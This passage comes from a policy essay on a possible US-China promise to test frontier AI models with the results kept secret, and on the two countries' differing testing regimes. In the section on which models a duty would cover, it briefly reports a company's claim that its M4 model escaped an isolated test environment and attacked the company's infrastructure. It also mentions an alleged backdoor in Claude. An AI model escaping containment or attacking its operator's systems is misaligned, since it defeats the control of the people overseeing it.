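Seeing test results would not let a rival destroy a country's AI models in a first strike, so the main nuclear reason for secrecy does not apply to most civilian AI. Disclosure could still do other harm. A report that a Chinese laboratory lacked the chips for a certain kind of training would show American officials where export controls were working. Details of a model's security flaws would help attackers target the companies using it. Foreign testers can already look for such flaws in open-weight models, so secrecy mainly protects unreleased and military systems.

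The nuclear argument applies more directly to military AI. Jiang Tianjiao (2026), who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, warns in *What is nuclear order?* that AI-assisted satellite reconnaissance could make hidden nuclear weapons easier to find, and so make states with small arsenals more afraid of a disarming strike. He still wants talks between China and the United States to increase transparency. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2025) suggests that each country strengthen its nuclear safety reviews on its own and share experience on "measures that can be openly discussed". This comes close to procedural reciprocity, though he does not use the term.

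His Fudan colleague Cai Cuihong explains more fully what reciprocity in AI could mean in *Shared safety responsibility* (2026). She writes that China can support compatible evaluation formats, shared terms for risks and exchanges on testing methods. She says it cannot accept intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering details, or one country's test results as an international standard. She does not say whether the two governments could show each other their own results.

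Cai and Jiang are scholars and do not speak for the government. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on the Beijing summit of May 2026, notes that such views help shape the Chinese debate but are not official policy. After the summit, officials announced only that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, without giving its scope.

### What equal procedures offer

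An agreement with the same duties for both sides would recognize the trailing state as a peer. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, already called both countries leading AI powers in May 2026 (Zhu 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). The United States has never formally accepted that the two countries are vulnerable to each other's nuclear retaliation, which is the recognition China wants in nuclear affairs. Zhao thought Beijing would need reassurance on this before substantive nuclear talks. An AI agreement could not provide that reassurance, but it would have the United States sign a text that treats the two countries alike. Pedrozo objected to a naval agreement that would treat China's navy as an equal, which shows that some Americans also think such recognition has value.

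If test results stay secret, the trailing state can sign without revealing how far behind it is. It can also keep trying to catch up, because a promise to test doesn't limit computing power or model capabilities. Numerical limits are much harder to agree on. In 2020 Zhao put the American nuclear arsenal at about 3,800 active warheads and the Chinese one at possibly fewer than 300. He wrote that China could have accepted parity but the United States could not. A shared procedure avoids that dispute because neither side has to build up or cut down to match the other.

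The trailing state may also learn about the leader's methods. Anyone can use published tests, but the people who run them know which give misleading results and how a model's performance changes with time and computing power. Regular meetings between technical staff could help the trailing state avoid some expensive mistakes.

NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat and expects American companies to obey the rules. This is an inference about China's intentions, and the hundreds of chemical inspections there do not fit it well. But a promise to test would be easier to cheat on than an inspection regime, so the suspicion could still affect what Washington is willing to sign.

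### Reasons to refuse

A trailing state might refuse equal procedures if the leading state could write the definitions. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the planned talks would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors. Suppose an agreement counted publishing a model's weights as that kind of spread. The same rule would then apply to both countries, but it would mainly burden Chinese developers that publish their weights and hardly affect leading American companies that keep theirs private. Cai objects to any arrangement in which one side writes the standards and the other submits to inspection, and to using security concerns to justify restrictions on open-source models. An article in Beijing Review (2026) proposes that the two countries recognise each other's standards. Neither would then decide the standards for both, but each would have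 to trust the other's tests.

Testing may also take a larger share of the trailing state's resources. By one estimate, OpenAI has 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek, so a test that used 1 percent of OpenAI's capacity would use 36 percent of DeepSeek's. The real difference would probably be smaller, because a less capable model may need fewer tests. New testing institutions require further resources, since a government without trained testers must hire them away from companies or rely on those companies to examine themselves. This objection is weaker for China, which already requires developers to register and test models, than for a country starting from nothing.

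A trailing state may also worry that a safety agreement could slow its efforts to catch up. If both states hold back each new model for two months of testing, the gap between them stays the same, but the trailing state can no longer close it by releasing models with less testing. American export controls on chips would continue. A promise only to test would not force either side to hold back a model that failed, but a government that had made that promise might find it awkward to release such a model. In the white paper, the Chinese government already accuses a few countries of restricting technology in the name of nonproliferation. It could easily see AI safety as the next justification for such restrictions.

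A trailing state could address some of these objections without refusing equal procedures. It could answer the first by helping to write the definitions, and the second by asking for a longer deadline or technical help. Export controls are harder to resolve because the leading state regards them as a separate matter of national security, and a promise to test gives it no reason to lift them.

### Cooperation despite distrust

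Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks the two governments can start cooperating on AI safety without settling their larger quarrels. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026), she argues that distrust makes some cooperation more urgent. If an AI system malfunctioned and disrupted another country's networks, its government might have little time to work out whether it was under attack. Her approach differs from the official preference for stabilising political relations first, although she too thinks progress requires a minimum of mutual confidence.

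She considers misuse by non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal groups, the most promising place to begin. On malfunctions, she thinks the two sides could agree on evaluation methods, testing before deployment and incident reporting, and she proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly. She also recommends emergency contact points between government agencies.

Xiao describes how political conditions worsened over the summer. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, Americans debated whether Chinese firms had trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards. A Chinese government database then listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff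 from using the model.

Her requests are modest. She wants no new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, less talk that presents every development in AI as part of a rivalry, and lasting opportunities for technical work. She also wants researchers to be able to meet online or in third countries without worrying that they will have trouble travelling afterwards. She addresses most of this advice to both governments, but the request about sanctions and restrictions is aimed mainly at Washington. She does not make lifting existing export controls a condition for talks, so her plan would do little to reassure a Chinese official who thought a safety agreement would slow China's efforts to catch up.

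She also criticises her own government. Beijing has called for substantive technical talks, but by September it had not published an agenda or specific goals for them. As a result, the United States was shaping many of the proposed topics, and China was more likely to have to negotiate over American definitions.

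## Why might a leading state accept or refuse equal procedures?

If the United States and China made the same promise to test their AI systems, it would add little work for the United States where its companies already run the tests. The American government could keep the results secret, and Chinese systems might become less likely to cause accidents that reach the United States. American officials and analysts still disagree about whether to sign any agreement with China. Some doubt that China would keep its word, and others worry that cooperation on safety would help it catch up.

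### What the leading state gains

By the summer of 2026 the American government was deciding who could use some of the country's strongest models. In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found unknown vulnerabilities in software, and withheld it from the public. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards, in June, and three days later the government ordered restrictions on foreign access to both models. It later lifted them for Fable 5 but not for the more capable Mythos 5. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, calls this a "de-facto licensing regime". A government that controls releases this closely would give up little by promising that companies will test models before releasing them.

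The same promise might require more change in China. The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) reported that the documents accompanying DeepSeek's V4 model omitted safeguards common in American laboratories. Chinese laboratories may lack the time or money for such work, or their models may not yet be powerful enough to need it. China already has mandatory tests, but Sheehan notes that the early rules aimed mainly to control the information that AI produced and spread.

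The Economist also described an arrangement much like procedural reciprocity, in which the two countries would adopt common measures of dangerous behaviour but withhold their findings. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, pointed out that data for monitoring AI safety is hard to distinguish from information that helps to develop AI. A government that withholds its results does not have to separate the two.

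An accident or attack involving a Chinese model could also harm Americans. Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, told an audience at the US Capitol in April 2026 that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". Criminals can use China's open-weight models as easily as anyone else, so American officials see China's AI industry as a particular source of risk.

It is hard for a leading state to protect its secrets and raise a rival's standards at the same time. If an agreement only included a promise to test, a Chinese laboratory that tests badly could continue to do so. To improve Chinese testing, American experts would probably have to explain some of their own methods.

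### Bessent's case for transparency

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the American side of the talks. In September 2026, after meeting the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, he said it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers. Bessent had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism*.

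By November, Bessent also expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the summit in Shenzhen that month, he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

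Bessent wants the talks to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. Sheehan explains that secrecy can be dangerous because leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume it has abandoned safety to win. That assumption gives them a reason to hurry too. Even a little information about the other side's testing could weaken this reason.

Bessent does not want transparency to slow American companies. In May he said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing was interested in guardrails because of that lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also doubted that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were this far ahead, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

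Critics can reply that Bessent has not said how much either side must reveal. After the September summit, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel or what each government would tell the other. Chinese officials have long seen transparency as something the strong demand of the weak, and Bessent's remarks about the American lead are unlikely to change their minds.

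The two sides may also use the same words differently. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, surveyed the prospects for talks in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026 and gave the example of Xi Jinping's call for "secure and controllable" AI. The phrase can mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. Two governments could exchange best practices for years without noticing that they had different dangers in mind. This is less of a problem for the incident channel, because a warning about a particular accident can be useful even between governments that agree on little else.

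### McGuire's plan to widen the lead first

Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council, thinks an effective safety agreement is unachievable for now. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he argues that China will not accept serious constraints while it believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. He wants the United States to widen its lead before negotiating.

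He estimated that China was eight months behind and would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power that year as American firms. Chinese companies could still buy some American chips, smuggle others and rent more through cloud services. He thought the lead could grow to eighteen or twenty-four months if Washington closed these loopholes. Beijing would then be frightened enough to welcome an agreement that placed even modest constraints on American AI, and would comply for fear that Washington would detect cheating and retaliate.

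MacCarthy and Schonander combine two separate passages from McGuire and present him as wanting agreements that constrain both China and the United States. McGuire expects serious safety agreements to place some constraints on China's AI development, but he mentions constraints on the United States only as something Beijing would come to want. He does not say how the burden should be divided.

He cites the 2024 Geneva talks, where the American government sent technical experts to discuss shared risks and the Chinese government sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He also observes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and that Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience. He would accept a dialogue in the meantime if it dealt only with safety. He would probably consider an equal promise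 to test harmless but of little use, since China could keep it and still close the gap.

Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, has made a related argument. In a policy memo that Domino Theory summarises, the company argued that if Chinese models caught up, firms in both countries would feel pressure to release products sooner and spend less time on safety. Both governments might then hesitate to regulate.

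Others think pressure would make an agreement less likely. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, argues that technical safety talks will be harder to hold if Americans publicly attribute Chinese progress to theft and loopholes. Sebastian Mallaby, a colleague of McGuire's at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider loosening export controls in return for a safety pact, because the controls have not stopped China from building powerful AI.

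Cold War history gives McGuire mixed support. The Soviet Union accepted the hotline when it was the weaker side, but it accepted the naval rules only after its fleet had grown. The evidence from 2026 is also inconclusive. The American lead appears to have grown during the year, and China accepted a dialogue and an incident channel, but McGuire himself says that Beijing had long sought a dialogue of this kind. A United States that was two years ahead would also have less reason to accept any constraint on itself, and McGuire does not explain why it would.

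### R Street's warning against signing

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, advises the American government to talk to China but sign nothing. In support, its *AI Dialogue with China* argues that two earlier treaties constrained only the parties that honoured them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without restriction, after the other parties had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

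R Street thinks AI would be even harder to regulate by treaty than navies were, because countries could at least count naval tonnage, while nobody can tell an AI research programme that follows the rules from one that breaks them. It also worries that a dialogue led by the Treasury will produce binding commitments and metrics because officials want something to announce at a summit.

But the treaties of 1922 and 1972 restricted weapons, whereas a promise to test does not restrict what a country may build. If the United States kept such a promise and China did not, American companies would lose some money and time on each release, but they would keep their models and whatever they had learned from the tests. The naval treaty is also weak evidence against equal duties, because it allowed Japan only about three-fifths of the battleship tonnage of Britain or the United States. Resentment of that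 ratio helped turn Japanese opinion against the treaty.

R Street advises signing nothing, but it seems to object mainly to enforceable limits on AI development. It praises the Cold War hotline, which the two superpowers created by signing a memorandum, and it supports voluntary norms and crisis channels.

Its worry that talks will drift towards such limits is harder to dismiss, because even a duty limited to testing can delay or discourage a release. A free press and independent courts would also make a broken promise harder to hide in the United States than in China, so the duty might bind American companies more tightly in practice.

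A country that leads in a technology has good reason to be wary of rules written largely by countries that do not have it. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the September summit Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control". China has pushed for a United Nations body on AI, and *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes its diplomats as being on an offensive.

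A promise that two governments each carry out for themselves need not lead to such rules, because it creates no international body and gives no third country a vote. But Kratsios's position would probably rule out an international monitor like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which The Economist mentioned as one way to check a more ambitious agreement. Each government would then have to rely on what it could observe for itself and what the other chose to show it.

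### Safety in parallel

Sheehan prefers parallel action, with each government acting for its own reasons, to talks aimed mainly at making promises. He argues that making advanced AI safe is a complex, changing problem, and that a government working on it only as a concession to a rival will do so half-heartedly. He therefore rejects any bargain in which China does more on safety in return for looser chip controls. If Chinese officials want only such a bargain, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

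Parallel action does not require trust. Sheehan accepts that Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but in a detailed conversation Americans can often tell whether the officials have thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. They learn more about Chinese competence this way than about Chinese intentions. Karson Elmgren, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, thinks parallel action could work with even less contact, because officials who read the same technical papers may reach reasonable decisions separately.

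MacCarthy and Schonander apply Sheehan's approach to the official dialogue. Under their proposal, each government would have its own reasons to test its models, apart from the other's agreement to do the same. Experts would discuss a short list of technical risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The agenda would leave out export controls and Chinese access to American models, and the Americans would not press China to restrict open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a possible model because they think each government affirmed a policy it already favoured for its own reasons.

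This approach works well for a test that takes little time or money and protects the country running it. It works less well for a measure that delays development by months, because each government may accept the delay only if the other does. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that this would help China catch up. If Chinese leaders reason the same way, neither government will slow down, even if both would prefer a mutual slowdown.

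For this reason some Americans want to go further. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urged the two governments to discuss the pace of the most advanced AI development. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, had called for an AI deal because they thought unchecked escalation could undermine global security. Sheehan concedes that parallel action might not be enough, and says governments would then have to adapt quickly.

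### When safety methods strengthen a rival

Exchanging safety methods carries a risk, because a method that makes AI safer may also make it more capable. The United States faced a similar problem with permissive action links, locks that prevent people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It shared this technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the danger of an accidental or rogue launch. Ding (2024) points out in *Keep your enemies safer* that the superpowers cooperated on nuclear safety even during the Cold War.

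American policymakers were more cautious about Pakistan. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), they feared that if locks gave Pakistan better control over its weapons, it would be encouraged to keep them at higher readiness, which would increase the overall risk. The lack of earlier contact between experts was another obstacle with both Pakistan and China. RAND concludes that some engagement with Chinese AI experts now could make cooperation possible later.

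RAND describes several ways AI safety research could help a competitor. Developers use human ratings to train models to behave well, but the same technique can train a model to follow any values the developer chooses, including Communist Party ideology. Developers can also use a test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks to train a model for cyberattacks. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would especially help companies short of chips. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that tests for abilities related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involve national security information that could leak to the other side.

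Sheehan accepts a small risk of this kind. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The figures are only illustrative, but a sensible rule would be to share techniques that improve safety much more than capability.

The Pakistani case suggests that sharing a safety technique may not reduce total harm, because the recipient may use the safer system more. Suppose "25 percent safer" means that a system causes a quarter fewer accidents per task. If its owner then trusts it with a third more tasks of the same kind, total accidents stay the same, since three-quarters of four-thirds is one. If the owner expands its use further, or gives it more dangerous military work, total harm could rise. But if the owner would have used the system just as widely without the technique, sharing it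 clearly improves safety. Applying Sheehan's rule therefore requires estimating how the rival will respond, which is harder than estimating what the technique does.

RAND argues that even if skilled Chinese researchers would soon discover most of these methods themselves, a lead of a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. It therefore considers procedures safer to discuss than techniques, and suggests topics such as risk management, danger thresholds and incident reporting. The United States might even learn from China about incident reporting. When RAND wrote in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of it, while Americans were still debating how to design it.

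### What promises add to parallel action

Promises matter most for an incident channel because neither government can run one alone. The two sides must at least agree on whom to contact and how. Even MacCarthy and Schonander, who want no negotiation over safety measures, suggest that the dialogue might include a commitment to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happens.

The benefit is smaller for testing. The Trump administration moved away from its hands-off approach to AI regulation in 2026, and it or a later administration could return to that approach. A promise to China would not prevent this, but it would give officials who wanted to keep the tests another argument. The promise would also give each side a recognised basis for complaint, as the 1972 naval agreement did at its annual reviews.

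However, disputes over other matters can interrupt a formal exchange, as the one over Taiwan interrupted the maritime meetings in 2022. A government that tests models mainly to honour a bargain might stop during such a dispute, while one that tests for its own protection has no reason to. Vague promises can also cause new disputes. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 the two countries agreed not to support the cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent" of helping their companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement did not last.

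Kimmel also asked thirteen people to rate twelve possible topics for an AI safety dialogue. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in unofficial talks between experts. The former officials thought only two topics had a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about almost every topic. The sample was tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the ratings suggest that negotiating with China tends to lower expectations.

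A promise would add the most when a safety measure is too burdensome for either country to adopt alone. Washington has shown little interest in such promises. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

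## What would a duty to test AI systems require if results stay secret?

If the United States and China promised each other to test their most capable AI systems and agreed to keep the results to themselves, each government would still have to decide which models to test, which dangers to look for, who runs the tests and when, what to do about a bad result, and how much to tell the other side. Both countries already have testing arrangements and have made these decisions quite differently. A vaguely worded promise would let both carry on as before.

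### Which models the duty covers

Federal testing in the United States is voluntary and depends on what a model can do. President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies can ask whether a model they are developing qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

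The administration finished the detailed framework for these reviews in August but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published it. By November the administration had declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, as Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*.

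China's system is mandatory and depends more on how people will use a model. Companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file their algorithms and a security assessment with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this filing as the main clearance mechanism for generative AI services. China may therefore require clearance for a modest public chatbot but not for a powerful model that a company uses only internally. In the United States, a chatbot with millions of users would probably avoid federal review if it had little hacking ability.

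The measure used for a shared threshold could decide whether China has any models to test. A threshold of 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index, as in the earlier example, would have excluded every Chinese model in December, including the highest-scoring one, MiniMax's M4. But MiniMax said that M4 had broken modern cryptographic schemes that no one had publicly reported breaking before. It had also combined software flaws to escape an isolated test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure, according to Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026). A threshold based on hacking ability might include M4.

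A testing clause that covered every model would shift more of the burden to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). That is about 150 a year, many times the number that would rank among the country's most capable.

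### One word for two kinds of test

Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents. They rated the two countries' agreement as moderate on model evaluations and on adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but weak on disclosing information. Moderate agreement meant that the two positions overlapped but differed in important ways. To reach these ratings, the researchers sorted 430 passages by the risk or kind of regulation each one discussed. Two of the researchers then judged the agreement on each subject separately and settled their differences by discussion.

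Both countries wanted tests before and after release, using standard methods, but they differed on what to test for. The American documents focused on abilities that threaten national security, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The Chinese documents focused more on the content a model produces, especially politically sensitive content.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, included hazardous chemicals in its safety benchmark, but under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. In American policy, by contrast, the question was how much more a model would help someone misuse such chemicals than the internet already could.

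In a content test, testers might ask a model how to make a toxic gas, and the model passes if it refuses. In an ability test, they would bypass the model's safeguards to see whether its instructions would help a determined criminal more than a search engine would. A knowledgeable model that always refuses could pass the content test and fail the ability test, while a weak model that repeats a dangerous sentence from a textbook could fail the content test and pass the ability test. Two governments could therefore both promise an "evaluation" of the same model, run different tests and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is safe.

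The study is a better guide to official priorities in 2024 than to current practice. Of its 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Biden that Trump has since rescinded. Chinese documents have also changed. In September 2024 the standards committee TC260 issued the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls a "toolbox" and not a new law. Version 2.0, issued a year later, covered loss of control over AI and its misuse in cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026), Version 3.0 extended oversight to AI agents and open-source models in September 2026. That month the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the country's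 AI regulator had brought up the risks of losing control of AI and of its use in biology.

Chinese testing seems to have changed less than these documents have. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the authorities were building a safety benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, found that regulators still concentrated on information security and content. American federal policy has become narrower, because the June order's benchmark measures only hacking.

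"Testing" can also mean checking that a product works. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to have specialists attack their models to find weaknesses before each release or update. For large models, they promised to prioritize testing of understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and of performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. A high score for reliable medical advice would not show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

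### Who tests, and when

Companies do much of the testing in both countries. The leading American laboratories have safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that set out which dangerous abilities they will look for and what they will do if they find them. Since January 1, 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish such frameworks. Mills reports penalties of up to $1 million. However, a draft federal bill would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

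The American government's own expertise is mostly in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models. But CAISI cannot stop a release, and its political position is weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. The NSA has more authority, but it was not designed to test AI models.

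In China, the CAC has authority but lacks the specialised capacity to judge the risks of the most advanced models. Technical bodies such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have more expertise but little power. Many belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that does not test models itself. Asia Society concludes that neither government has a clearly empowered evaluator. If the two presidents promised that "each government shall test", officials in both capitals would first have to decide which agency was responsible.

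They could avoid this by promising only to "ensure testing", which a company's own test could satisfy in either the United States or China. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American documents treated outside testers as desirable, while in China they were an option for companies that could not do the work themselves.

The burden of government reviews would fall unevenly. If reviewers had each model for 30 days, as the American order allows, the leading state's twenty reviews a year in the earlier example would total 600 days, so its government would usually be reviewing one or two models at once. The trailing state's two reviews would total 60 days. But several people told Asia Society that American chip restrictions can make AI less safe by leaving Chinese companies with fewer resources for testing. Many of them want those restrictions eased, so they have an interest in making this argument,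 but it is plausible.

The timing of tests matters more for open-weight models. If a test finds a problem a week after release, a company that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, neither the company nor its government can recall them. Testing by the day of release might therefore be early enough for most American flagship models but too late for a Chinese model whose weights are published that day. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further, so a useful test has to include versions without safeguards.

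Chinese companies have begun to respond to this problem. Ma reports that several are delaying publication of the weights of their most advanced models. MiniMax restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and will offer them to a small group of Chinese research institutions. DeepSeek published a policy in December with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. If these practices last, Chinese officials could accept a duty to test before publication without asking much more of these companies.

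### What happens after a bad result

A promise to test would not stop a state from releasing a model that failed. The June order does not let officials block a release, but the American government had other ways to intervene that summer. In June, restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models forced the company to withdraw the models from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

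The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these reviews are voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a critic of the administration and infers the pressure from the order of events, but the inference is reasonable. It suggests that foreign governments would find the text of American policy a poor guide to what officials will do. China might sign an agreement with a government that says it has no licensing system, then watch that government hold back a model.

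China has a more formal way to stop a release, because a company may be unable to launch a service without clearance. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes this point in its title. But officials have used their powers for other purposes. Mills describes penalties in 2026 for apps that broke the rules on labelling AI-generated content, and such violations are much easier to detect than a dangerous ability.

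Legal liability may affect how hard companies look for problems. According to Yablonskaya's *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, China's Supreme People's Court has said that a provider is liable for harm from generative AI software only if the provider was at fault. A company that found a danger and released the model anyway would presumably be easier to find at fault. Companies might therefore prefer tests that reveal little, unless courts also treated weak testing as a fault. An agreement could discourage this by specifying the dangers that testers must look for and requiring a written record of their findings, even if the record stayed secret.

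### How much the other state learns

Parties that keep test results secret can still choose what else to disclose. Disclosure can range from a bare promise to full results. None of the examples below comes from an exchange between the American and Chinese governments, but each shows that its level of disclosure is possible in practice.

| Level of disclosure | What the other state learns | Existing example |
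|---|---|---|
| Bare promise | The state says that it tests | The American framework of August 2026, whose contents are secret |
| Published procedure | Which systems, risks and stages the rules cover | China's published safety requirements for generative AI services |
| Shared methods | How to carry out a test or build a safeguard | Methods for a nuclear safeguard, which American developers share through an industry group |
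| Confirmation of a named test | A particular kind of test took place | American government tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks |
| Full results | What the testers found | CAICT's published results for coding models |

Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help spread nuclear or radiological weapons. Under the same programme, the agency and Anthropic developed classifiers, automatic filters that detect dangerous nuclear conversations. Asia Society reports that the method for building them is being shared with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A government can therefore confirm that it tests for a danger, and help others guard against it, without revealing what its tests found.

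Publishing the procedure would be easier for China than for the United States, although the weaker state usually seems to lose more from transparency. TC260's requirements for generative AI are public, and foreign researchers have translated them. The American benchmark is classified because its thresholds could reveal what the government knows about cyberattack and defence. But the administration could still publish an outline of its framework, including the kinds of model it covers and the length of each review, while keeping the thresholds secret.

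Sharing methods would help when the two sides' tests differ, because each side would see what the other means by an evaluation. Some methods would have to stay secret, though, because they could add to a rival's capabilities or reveal sensitive information about weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests that shared protocols are one of the more suitable areas for rivals to work on together. It also cites a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, but those two governments are allies.

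A notice confirming that a specific test took place reveals little, especially if it follows the model's public release. The other state already knows by then that the model exists, and would learn only that someone had checked it for, say, help with cyberattacks. The notice is still worth more than a general assurance, because a leak could disprove a statement that names a model, a danger and a date. A government that falsely says "we test our models" can always point to some test. Outside tests of released Chinese models and independent evaluators inside American laboratories might also raise doubts about a false notice.

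The companies already disclose very different amounts about their test results. American laboratories describe tests for dangerous abilities in the documents they publish with their models. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for only 31 of the 857 Chinese models, and nine of those results were available by launch. China Economic Review notes that companies may have run other tests privately. A secrecy rule between governments would therefore protect more unpublished information about Chinese models than about American ones, unless American companies began to publish less.

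Chinese institutions publish some test results. CAICT has released its results for coding models, which the newsletter AI Safety in China describes as CAICT's first full publication of this evaluation. The two governments could also exchange a summary grade without the findings behind it. A draft Chinese standard already sorts AI applications into five security levels and assigns each the strictest level that applies, according to China Briefing. A grade would show roughly how dangerous a government thinks a model is, which might embarrass the trailing state and reveal more than the leading state wants to share.

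### A loose clause and a tight one

A loose version of the duty might read:

> Each party shall carry out appropriate evaluations of its advanced AI models, as it deems necessary.

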